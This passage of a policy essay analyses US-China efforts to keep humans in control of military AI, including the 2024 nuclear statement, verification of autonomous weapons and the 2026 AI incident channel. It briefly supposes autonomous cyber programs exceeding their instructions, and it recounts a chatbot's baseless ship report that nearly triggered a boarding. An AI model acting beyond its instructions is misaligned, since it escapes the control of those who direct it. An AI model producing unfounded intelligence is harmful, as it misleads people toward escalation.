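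In September 2024 China declined to endorse a document from a summit in Seoul that contained a similar promise, but two months later Xi accepted one. The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) records Sullivan's reply when a reporter asked what had changed: "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." Part of the explanation may be that the Lima sentence covers only the nuclear decision, whereas the Seoul text, like the American promise of 2022, covered actions that inform such a decision. Beijing may also have preferred a statement negotiated directly with Washington to one that many governments had helped to write.

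### What one sentence leaves out

In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders affirm "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". On military AI in general, they commit only to developing it "in a prudent and responsible manner", which rules out no weapon. Dawn reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. Tsinghua CISS, the Chinese partner in the Track II dialogue, later described the consensus as ensuring that nuclear weapons are always under human control, which is broader than human control over the decision to use them.

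The narrower wording leaves out early warning. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and held off telling his superiors, as The Diplomat's *Can China and the US Find Common Ground* (2024) recounts. Petrov had no power to launch anything; his job was to interpret warnings. A government could give that job to software without breaking the Lima promise, as long as a person still decided how to respond.

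Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any night is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one quiet night in 1,000. Because quiet nights are so much more common, only about 9 per cent of its alarms are real. Now suppose that a separate radar, which detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, also reports missiles. If its errors are independent of the first system's, the chance of a real attack rises to about 91 per cent. But if the same program interprets the data from both, the radar report may repeat the first mistake. A president with full control over the decision, but very little over the evidence, would then see two systems agree and believe the chance of an attack was 91 per cent when it could still be close to 9.

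Advice to commanders raises the same difficulty. A program that ranks a leader's options, or estimates how many missiles will survive if the leader waits, can shape the decision even when only the leader has the authority to make it. Time pressure makes this worse. The Pentagon's annual reports describe China as working towards the ability to launch its missiles on warning, before incoming ones land, as the United States already can.

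Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The American pace seems modest. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) reports that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although it is bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems. The Pentagon is mainly interested in AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work, and has used it to support intelligence and planning for strikes on Iran. Most of the military AI build-up is therefore in areas that the Lima promise does not cover.

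### What an unchecked promise is worth

A promise is informative only if a government that meant to break it would be less likely to make it than one that meant to keep it. In the original payoff example, state A restrains its military AI only if it puts the chance of B restraining at 2/3 or more. Suppose A puts that chance at 0.6, and B then promises restraint. If an honest B would always promise and a dishonest B would promise 90% of the time, A's estimate rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9), or 0.625, and A still races. If a dishonest B would promise only half the time, perhaps because it feared a leak or objections from its own officers, A's estimate rises to 0.75 and A holds back, even though B has allowed no inspections.

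The nuclear promise was easy for both governments to make because neither had much to gain by breaking it. Sullivan told reporters he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026) identifies the primacy of human control led by the Communist Party as a defining principle of the Chinese debate. A party that guards its command of the army so closely is unlikely to let a machine start a nuclear war. Party control offers less reassurance about other weapons, because a swarm of autonomous weapons could choose its own targets in a war that the party had ordered and still directed.

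So the promise probably did little to reduce fear, because few officials on either side had expected the other to automate its launch decisions. It is more useful as protection against a later change of mind, because a Chinese or American officer who proposed an automatic launch system would now have to explain why the leader should break a public commitment. Scharre and Depp, who had argued for such a statement, call it a valuable first step. Sullivan said he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would keep the promise, but in 2026 Trump and Xi endorsed human control in broader terms.

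Chinese officials also use the principle to criticise Washington. In March 2026 journalists asked China's defence ministry spokesperson, Jiang Bin, about reports that the Pentagon was demanding unrestricted use of American companies' AI. Jiang answered that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to China Daily's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang also warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death" and referred to the film *The Terminator*, according to TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits*. China's white papers describe military AI mostly as a worldwide trend, so this was an unusually direct complaint about American practice. American officials were more likely to take it as an accusation than as a promise about Chinese weapons.

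### A directive, a declaration and three summits

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, but senior officials must approve most of them before development begins and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review when the military need is urgent. Some defensive systems, such as guns that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision, do not need the review. Engineers must test weapons under realistic conditions, and again after changing the software.

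An officer could exercise "appropriate" judgement by approving each target, or by choosing a stretch of sea and an hour of the day and leaving a drone to find the ships. But because the directive is public, Chinese planners have a better idea of how the Pentagon approves weapons than American planners have of the Chinese process. It cannot reassure Chinese planners much about the future, because Washington can rewrite it unilaterally.

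In February 2023 the State Department tried to turn some of this practice into an international norm with its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration is not legally binding, but governments that endorse it agree to review weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The final version, published that November, dropped the first version's commitment to human control over nuclear decisions. More than 50 governments endorsed the declaration, but China did not.

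Meanwhile, the Netherlands and South Korea had started a series of summits on responsible military AI. The United States and China both backed a short call to action at the first summit, in The Hague. Neither joined the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*. Chinese delegation head Li Chijiang still used the meeting to promote China's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence".

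| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague call to action, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Wrote and endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Seoul blueprint, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Lima nuclear statement, November 2024 | Agreed | Agreed |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China accepted the vaguest of these texts and the one it had negotiated bilaterally with Washington. This could mean that Beijing wants to help write the rules, or that it avoids detailed ones. Washington promoted these efforts under Biden but stepped back under Trump, while asking Congress for far more money for drones. No text that both governments accepted restricts a conventional weapon.

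### Drafting rules in Geneva

The only talks that might produce such a restriction take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, they agreed to start drafting rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to produce a text, but the parties did not settle whether it will be legally binding, as The Science Diplomat reported that month.

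Most of the governments present wanted more, and seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Guardian and Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) both blamed Russian objections for the outcome. JURIST also blamed the United States in the headline of *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Washington had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, so a binding mandate would have faced a serious obstacle even without Russia's objections.

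The United States and China both support human control, but their positions are further apart than this suggests. In a 2022 working paper for the talks, Beijing supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want a weapon they could not stop, so China would give up almost nothing by accepting this ban. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) object that thresholds of this kind exclude most of the systems that armed forces already use or will soon have. Washington can use a broader definition because it does not propose a ban. Its definition includes any system that can find and attack targets with lethal force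 without further intervention by an operator, which critics say is so broad that it might cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

The same convention has already produced a ban without inspections, a 1995 protocol that outlaws lasers designed to blind people. Both the United States and China joined it. But blinding lasers were never central to either country's war plans, whereas drones that can attack without an operator are central to plans for a war over Taiwan. Violations would also be harder to identify with drones, because a ship's wreck would not show whether a person had approved the attack, while a victim's injuries would help to reveal the use of a blinding laser.

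### Checking software that can change overnight

A drone that waits for human approval may differ only in software from one that attacks by itself, and often the same drone can do both. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues note that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes depending on the mission. A military that intends to keep an operator in charge can therefore also have the autonomous version, and it has a strong reason to use that version in a war because jamming can cut the operator's link to the drone.

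On-site inspection would be the most direct way to check. Suppose Chinese inspectors visited an American base and recorded a digital fingerprint of a drone's program, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. On their next visit they could tell whether the program was the same, but not what it did, and technicians could install a different one the day after they left. Inspectors have more time to detect violations of missile treaties, because building extra missiles takes years and requires factories and launch sites. To learn what the drone's software did, inspectors would have to examine it closely, and they would also learn how to jam or fool it. Neither government is likely to allow this while each is preparing for a possible war with the other.

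Sharing test records would be less intrusive. If China published an equivalent of the American directive, and each side explained how it tests weapons before fielding them, both might worry less about accidents. This would not reduce the fear of deliberate attack, since a well-tested autonomous weapon is more dangerous to face. A rival could also use detailed results to find weaknesses. A targeting model that works in European forests may fail in an East Asian climate, and an army would not want its opponent to know which conditions cause failures. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues add that current certification procedures come from conventional weapons and offer little guidance on measuring AI. The two militaries could realistically exchange their test procedures, but probably not the results.

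Logs could help settle disputes about what happened in an attack. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed that armed forces keep a sealed record of each engagement, including the operator's decision, and lodge a digital fingerprint of it with an international body. If another government later questioned the attack, the owner could open the record, and the body could confirm that nobody had altered it since it was sealed. The body could not tell from the fingerprint whether the record was honest to begin with. A military would also be reluctant to open its records during a war. The method is better suited to peacetime incidents, such as an uncrewed boat ramming a coast guard ship in the South China Sea, when the owner would have a reason to reveal a little data to prove that nobody had ordered the collision.

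Limits on visible features can be checked without inspecting software. Satellites can count large uncrewed submarines, ships and jets, and analysts can estimate a vehicle's range from its size and tests. The two governments could cap the number of such vehicles or keep armed ones out of agreed areas. The limits would also have to cover remotely piloted vehicles, because outsiders cannot tell them from autonomous ones, so each military would have to accept limits on more of its forces. The Pentagon wants drones to offset China's larger numbers of ships and missiles, so an equal cap on drones alone would favour China. Small drones are almost impossible to count, because they fit in shipping containers and can be made in factories that produce camera drones.

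Agreeing to keep armed uncrewed vessels out of certain areas is more promising than setting caps, because each navy could watch for them near its own coast without seeing any code, and neither would have to scrap anything. Such a rule would be hardest to apply around Taiwan, where these vessels are most useful to both sides. A promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles also looks achievable. Outsiders could not verify it fully, but they could watch for the special storage sites, guards and handling equipment that nuclear weapons require, and neither government would be giving up a weapon it depends on.

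### A paper from both sides

In September 2026, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* extended the argument to cyberspace. It contains separate proposals by an American author, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese author, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, both of whom took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. Reuters described the proposals in a report carried by AsiaOne and in The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*.

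Sisson is mainly concerned with who starts an attack, and proposes that only people should have the authority to launch an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command and communications systems or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous program could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country it hit might have only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack. The rule would still allow people to order attacks on those targets.

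Jiang wants explicit red lines that bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and wants the two countries to protect energy, finance and healthcare too. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Above all, Jiang wants both governments to define "meaningful human control" in the same way, since otherwise each could use the phrase to justify a different degree of autonomy. *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, which Jiang wrote for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network earlier in the year, called for more research on real military systems to find out what such control looks like in practice.

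Jiang and Sisson agree on nuclear command systems, where an agreement would be easiest to reach. They differ most over civilian infrastructure. Jiang's list would appeal to American officials who have found Chinese hackers inside such networks, but they would ask whether China was ready to remove the access it already has. Sisson's rule that only people may start these attacks requires less of both governments. It would also help without verification, because a government that let a program start an attack, even by mistake, would have broken its word. Each side would therefore have a reason to keep such programs under tight control. A government under attack would still have to decide, within minutes, whether to believe that the attack was a mistake.

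Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that the principle of human launch authority needs "operational safeguards" to mean anything, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had already urged Trump in May to move talks on nuclear AI to the working level, where experts could deal with the details. They could begin with the early-warning example. Each side could promise that a person will examine the original sensor data before an alarm reaches the leader, and that no single program will interpret both the satellite and the radar data. Neither side could inspect the other's arrangement, but each would have its own reasons to keep to it, because a false alarm could lead it to start a nuclear war by mistake.

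## Talks and the channel for AI incidents

Specialists from the United States and China have discussed AI and national security for seven years, and officials have discussed AI's risks since 2024, with long gaps. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents. At best, these steps would make each side less likely to mistake the other's malfunction for an attack, and neither step limits any weapon.

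### From glossaries to Geneva

The unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026 and produced three reports on terminology, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that each team wrote its own list of definitions so that each could see what the other meant. The lists show where the teams disagree without requiring either to give up its definitions, but neither government has to adopt the terms.

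The first official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, covered the risks of AI technology, global governance and other matters of concern to either side. The governments held no second round before Joe Biden left office, although Biden and Xi agreed their statement on nuclear weapons that November. Trump and Xi said in Busan, South Korea, in 2025 that they would cooperate on AI, and agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue.

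### Two accounts of each summit

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that threatened national security. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next day that chip controls were not part of the talks and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted. By the end of the week, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments had announced a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews quotes both announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

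| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next round | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the phrase "artificial intelligence" and wants people to say "super intelligence" instead. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept the old one. A Chinese official who took "super intelligence" in the researchers' sense, as AI far more capable than humans, might conclude that an ordinary drone malfunction did not count as an incident for the channel.

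The governments also disagree about when the dialogue began. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying the first dialogue took place at the New York trade talks. By that count, the round due in November would be the second.

A near miss may have given the channel some urgency. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026) retells a CNN report published two days before Bessent and He met. In the spring, during the US conflict with Iran, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were assembling to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN, and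 China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the incident.

Trump and Xi agreed in May to open a dialogue, four months before CNN published its report. Huxiu infers from the dates that the report led to the channel, but neither government has linked the two. American officials may have known about the near miss long before the public did. The channel would have done little to prevent the near miss. The Americans did not know they had made a mistake until the analyst caught it, so they had nothing to warn Beijing about. Beijing had no reason to call them because it did not know that an operation was under way.

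The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and that people should always take part in military decisions that use it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 promise beyond nuclear weapons, but VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement. The Chinese account was broader and vaguer. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

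Even Bessent's version permits a lot, and neither military would have to cancel a programme to comply with it. A drone boat that sinks one patrol vessel has arguably not taken "major" military action, and a commander who orders a swarm into the Taiwan Strait has taken part in the decision.

The two governments differed more openly on regulation. Euronews' headline was *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. Washington had announced its rule on rented chips three days before the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", a phrase Chinese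 officials now apply to the whole relationship.

### Is anyone answering?

There is little sign that the channel works yet. On 11 November, more than six weeks after the two governments announced it, Bessent said at a dinner in New York that he hoped to build a risk-notification system with China and exchange standards for testing large models, according to iFeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) ("Bessent: US to focus on 'super intelligence' with China in Shenzhen"). Six days later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Huxiu adds that they had not agreed on who decides whether an incident is serious enough to report.

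The dialogue's status is also unclear. An article by Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin on 24 November still described the next round as due that month. As of early December, neither government is known to have announced that it took place. Bessent had planned to discuss the subject in Shenzhen, so either government could describe those conversations as the promised round. Officials may also have met or tested a line without announcing it. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

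The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow started faster than the channel Trump and Xi announced. The US and Soviet governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, with an annex that specified the cable route, the backup radio link and the teleprinters at each end. The line opened about ten weeks later, on 30 August. By early December 2026, about ten weeks had also passed since Trump and Xi's announcement.

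### What confidence-building measures do

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues for judging the dialogue and channel as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. They would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance of power, and neither includes verification or enforcement. But they could help each government understand what the other is doing, and so make an accident less likely to escalate.

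In the payoff example, such measures can raise p, the estimated chance of restraint, or stop it from falling after an accident, but they do not change the payoffs.

The Moscow-Washington hotline shows the benefit. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about half a day to reach President Kennedy in translation. The hotline carried typed messages so that nobody would have to rely on a hurried interpreter. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft from a carrier in the Mediterranean, where a Soviet fleet was also operating. Soviet officers would have seen the aircraft anyway, but Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that they were only going to investigate.

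In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear accidents and certain planned missile launches. Lawfare proposes an American-Chinese version for AI, in which each side would notify the other of major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems. Notice of training runs would be harder to arrange, because private companies carry them out and regard the details as trade secrets. Beijing has shown some willingness to give notice of military activity. In September 2024 it told Washington in advance that it would fire an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

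In the years before the Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other so closely that they sometimes collided. Under the agreement, the two navies promised to keep clear, signal their manoeuvres, stop aiming guns and missiles at each other's ships in mock attacks, and meet every year to go over what had gone wrong. It covered how ships behaved and did not limit their number. Dangerous encounters became less common, and the navies kept the agreement through the hostility of the early 1980s. But it could not stop a deliberate act. In 1988 two Soviet warships were ordered to bump two American ones in the Black Sea to protest at their route, and did so.

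These examples only partly apply to AI. Naval officers on both sides could see a collision and agree that it had happened. An AI incident might be a false report on an analyst's screen or a program spreading through a network, and the country harmed might not notice it for weeks. The 1972 rules also relied on a captain being able to read a signal and answer it, so uncrewed boats would need software that recognises such signals or an operator watching at all times.

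### Calls that Beijing did not take

American officials have often struggled to reach Beijing during crises. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin, then China's president, did not take a call from President Clinton for about a week. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft in 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone who could speak for the government. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes the most recent case, in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to call the Chinese defence minister on a line the two militaries had set up for crises, but the PLA did not connect the call.

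China's defence ministry said afterwards that, by shooting down the balloon, the United States had failed to create the right atmosphere for a conversation. Beijing treated a call as a favour it could grant or withhold, while Washington saw it as a safety measure. Chinese officials also object that rules for safe encounters make it less risky for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China. Chinese officers may also have nothing to say on a call until the party leadership has decided what happened.

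The Chinese military has answered at least one high-level American call. Lawfare cites a call in which General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that the United States was not about to launch a surprise attack. But that call came before any incident, when nobody in Beijing had to explain a mistake or respond to an insult.

### A collision at night

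Suppose an American uncrewed boat rams a Chinese coast guard ship at night in the South China Sea. The Chinese captain radios the boat and gets no reply, because nobody is aboard. The operator, on a distant ship, has lost the video feed. Officers in Beijing can think of three explanations: somebody ordered the attack, somebody else has taken control of the boat, or its software has failed.

The American commander in the Pacific would most naturally call the head of the PLA's Southern Theatre Command, which covers those waters. The holders of these two posts spoke by video for the first time in September 2024. The new incident channel might not help much here. Bessent and He negotiated it alongside tariffs, and according to EconoTimes, Bessent described it as a way to warn of serious incidents involving a country's own models. A treasury official would not know where the boat was, so the channel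 would need a military officer at each end.

The commander could give the time and position of the collision, say that the boat was not under American control and when its engine should shut down, and add that every other American uncrewed boat nearby would stop and then withdraw. None of this reveals any software. Explaining why the operator lost control would be riskier, because if Chinese jamming had caused the failure, the PLA would learn that its jamming worked. The damaged boat might contain the most valuable secrets. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines, and Beijing returned it five days later after talks. The Pentagon could ask for the boat back but could not count on China returning it unopened.

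The call may reassure Beijing only a little, because an attacker could also use it as cover. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese officers put the chance of a deliberate attack at 30 per cent. They believe that the Americans would call within ten minutes in 80 per cent of accidents and 60 per cent of deliberate attacks. A call within that time would lower their estimate of a deliberate attack only to about 24 per cent.

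Now suppose the commander calls and the other boats also stop, which Chinese radar can confirm. An attacker would want to keep its boats in action, so assume this would follow 80 per cent of accidents but only 10 per cent of deliberate attacks. The estimated chance that the incident was deliberate then drops to about 5 per cent, mostly because the boats stopped rather than because the commander called.

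Having a channel also makes the lack of a call informative. Without a channel, Chinese officers' estimate would stay at 30 per cent. With a working channel and the same figures, it rises to about 46 per cent if no call comes. A poorly staffed channel could therefore do harm, because one side may read the lack of a call as a sign of guilt when the other's duty officer was waiting for permission. The danger would be greater if a Chinese boat had rammed an American ship, because the PLA would then have to call first. Regular test calls would help by showing each side how quickly the other usually responds.

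Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to make a habit of talking before an AI crisis occurs. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing group modelled on the maritime safety talks the two militaries have held since 1998. They argue that such talks can last if they are regular, narrow in subject and useful to both sides. The maritime talks are an imperfect model, though, because Beijing suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed in 2024.

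### Which risks to tackle first

In 2025, members of the Track II dialogue proposed an agenda for regular meetings, in the same exchange that contains Xiao's account of the security dilemma. Melanie Sisson of Brookings opened the exchange by dividing an AI crisis into four phases: something starts it, a machine acts, the action causes harm, and the injured country responds. The cause may be a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI provocatively. Governments cannot deal with every cause at once, so Sisson offered three ways of ranking them.

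The most familiar way to rank incidents is to multiply the probability of each event by its seriousness. Sisson points out that there is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities. Suppose drone collisions have a one in five chance of causing a crisis in a given year and a seriousness of 10, for a score of 2. Suppose a false nuclear warning has a seriousness of 1 million. At a probability of one in 10,000, it scores 100 and ranks first, but at one in a million, it scores 1 and ranks second. Delegations could therefore agree on how serious each event would be and still disagree about which to discuss.

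Sisson's second method counts the scenarios in which each type of system could cause a crisis, and the third is based on how soon each system will be ready for use. Both would probably put drones near the top, because armed forces already have them and they meet in many places. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua thought readiness was the most practical guide, but warned that an immature technology can enter service suddenly. He therefore proposed starting with systems near deployment while watching the rest.

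Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, looked for measures that neither government would regret even if relations worsened. His list includes notice of exercises with drone swarms, a standard procedure for communication after an AI system causes unintended harm, and agreed ways to verify that a message from the other government is genuine. He also proposed that a person must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between the two militaries. That rule would help in the collision example, because each side would have promised in advance that no machine would fire back on its own.

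The two Tsinghua scholars both called for red lines but meant different things by them. Sun wanted to put certain military uses of AI off limits to everyone, which is close to arms control. Xiao wanted each government to define the sensitive areas where it will not cooperate and then stop enlarging them, which is partly a complaint about American export controls. Two officials could agree on "red lines" and mean different things by the term, which is a good argument for the glossaries.

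Xiao accepts that the two countries will compete, but Xiao's first recommendation is that they stop describing the competition as zero-sum or existential. This addresses the suspicion surrounding an accident, while Sisson concentrated on the accident itself. Both matter in the collision example, because a procedure determines whether Beijing receives a call and suspicion determines its starting figure of 30 per cent.

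Military AI may come late on the official agenda. In 2026, Sun advised the two governments to build on principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks. Tsinghua CISS recommends that the renewed dialogue begin with AI misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups, where cooperation would be easiest. If officials follow this advice, they may build working relationships useful later, but the drone programmes will meanwhile continue without discussion.

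### Changing the reports themselves

If threat reports help to drive the rivalry, another option is to write them differently. Four changes seem possible, only one of which is close to anything people have publicly proposed.

One proposal is shared definitions. The Track II teams have written parallel glossaries, and Kahl wants the governments to agree on categories of AI failure and of dangerous military action. Kahl had incidents in mind, but by inference the same idea could apply to threat reports. The Pentagon could print the Chinese definition of "intelligentized warfare" beside its own whenever it uses the term, so that readers would see whether China had fielded a system or only adopted a slogan.

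The other three changes are inferences from the theory, and nobody is known to have proposed them for reports on AI. One is to attach a confidence level to each important claim. American intelligence agencies already have rules for expressing uncertainty, and in a public summary in 2007 they judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Analysts writing a report on China might express high confidence that Xi has ordered the PLA to adopt AI, but low confidence that the PLA has worked out how to fight with it.

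The payoff example shows how such a label could change a decision. An American official puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 0.75, above the threshold of 2/3 at which American restraint is worthwhile. A report then claims that China has finished a plan for AI warfare, which would lower the chance to 0.5 if true. An official who takes the claim as certain will choose to race. If the report gives the claim only a 30 per cent chance of being true, the new estimate is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75, or 0.675, which is still just above the threshold. At 40 per cent the estimate would be 0.65 and the official would race, so honest labels would sometimes increase alarm when the evidence is good.

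The Pentagon could also brief Chinese officials shortly before it publishes its annual report. The officials would have no veto, but they could point out a mistranslation and would not first learn of a harsh passage from the news. Members of Congress might accuse the Pentagon of letting Beijing edit an American document, so the Pentagon would probably need to publish the report unchanged and list any Chinese objections separately.

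Publishing corrections would be easier. Each year the Pentagon could list the claims in its previous report that later evidence had weakened. American analysts would benefit even if Beijing ignored the list, though some corrections would reveal how intelligence agencies had learned the truth. Chinese scholars could do the same in their journals. For example, they could reduce one exaggerated fear by noting that the $4.6 billion of American AI contracts was only a ceiling.

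Toda Peace Institute's *Toward A ‘Reassurance Spiral’ in US-China Relations* recommends unilateral steps that carry little political risk at home and serve a government's own priorities. More accurate reports would meet both conditions. They might still have little effect on weapons programmes, since the drone build-up has causes that better reporting would not remove, and Beijing has no comparable annual report to moderate in return.

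### The case against talking

Critics of the talks argue that Beijing uses dialogue to buy time and look responsible, and suspends it whenever it wants to punish Washington. ChinaTalk lists the interruptions after the Belgrade embassy bombing, the EP-3 collision and Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Summit promises don't always last either. During Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking. Such thefts seemed to fall for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The new arrangements have no penalties, and those who expect China to cheat see no reason for it to report an embarrassing accident.

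Beijing is suspicious too. Washington invited it to discuss AI risks while further restricting China's access to AI chips, and Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official could see the dialogue as a way for Washington to learn about Chinese AI while holding it back. aisafetychina's *China US launch AI dialogue* quotes a Chinese expert who supports incident reporting but warns against making AI security an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian technology as a military matter.

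The charge of delay is easier to answer, because nothing that Trump and Xi announced in 2026 requires the Pentagon to postpone a drone or a chip rule. The Pentagon was setting up a new command for autonomous weapons in the same months. China cannot gain time from talks that do not slow the United States. Delay would be a serious concern only if Washington began to hold back weapons or controls to keep the talks going, as it may already have done with arms for Taiwan.

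The lack of enforcement matters less for a warning than for a limit on weapons. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that cooperation on AI requires mutual self-interest rather than trust. A government whose boat has gone astray wants its rival to know it was an accident, so it has a reason to call even without a threat of punishment. It loses that reason when the truth is shameful or the act was deliberate, and the channel will be of little use in those cases.

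The critics' strongest argument is about reliability. A channel attached to trade talks could close in the next tariff dispute, and one that depends on Beijing's willingness to answer could fail in a crisis over Taiwan, when the two militaries would need it most. The governments could reduce the first risk by moving the channel out of the trade talks and giving it to duty officers who test it every day, as American and Soviet operators did with the hotline. Nobody can remove the second risk in advance, because Beijing may always refuse to answer as a way of sending a message.
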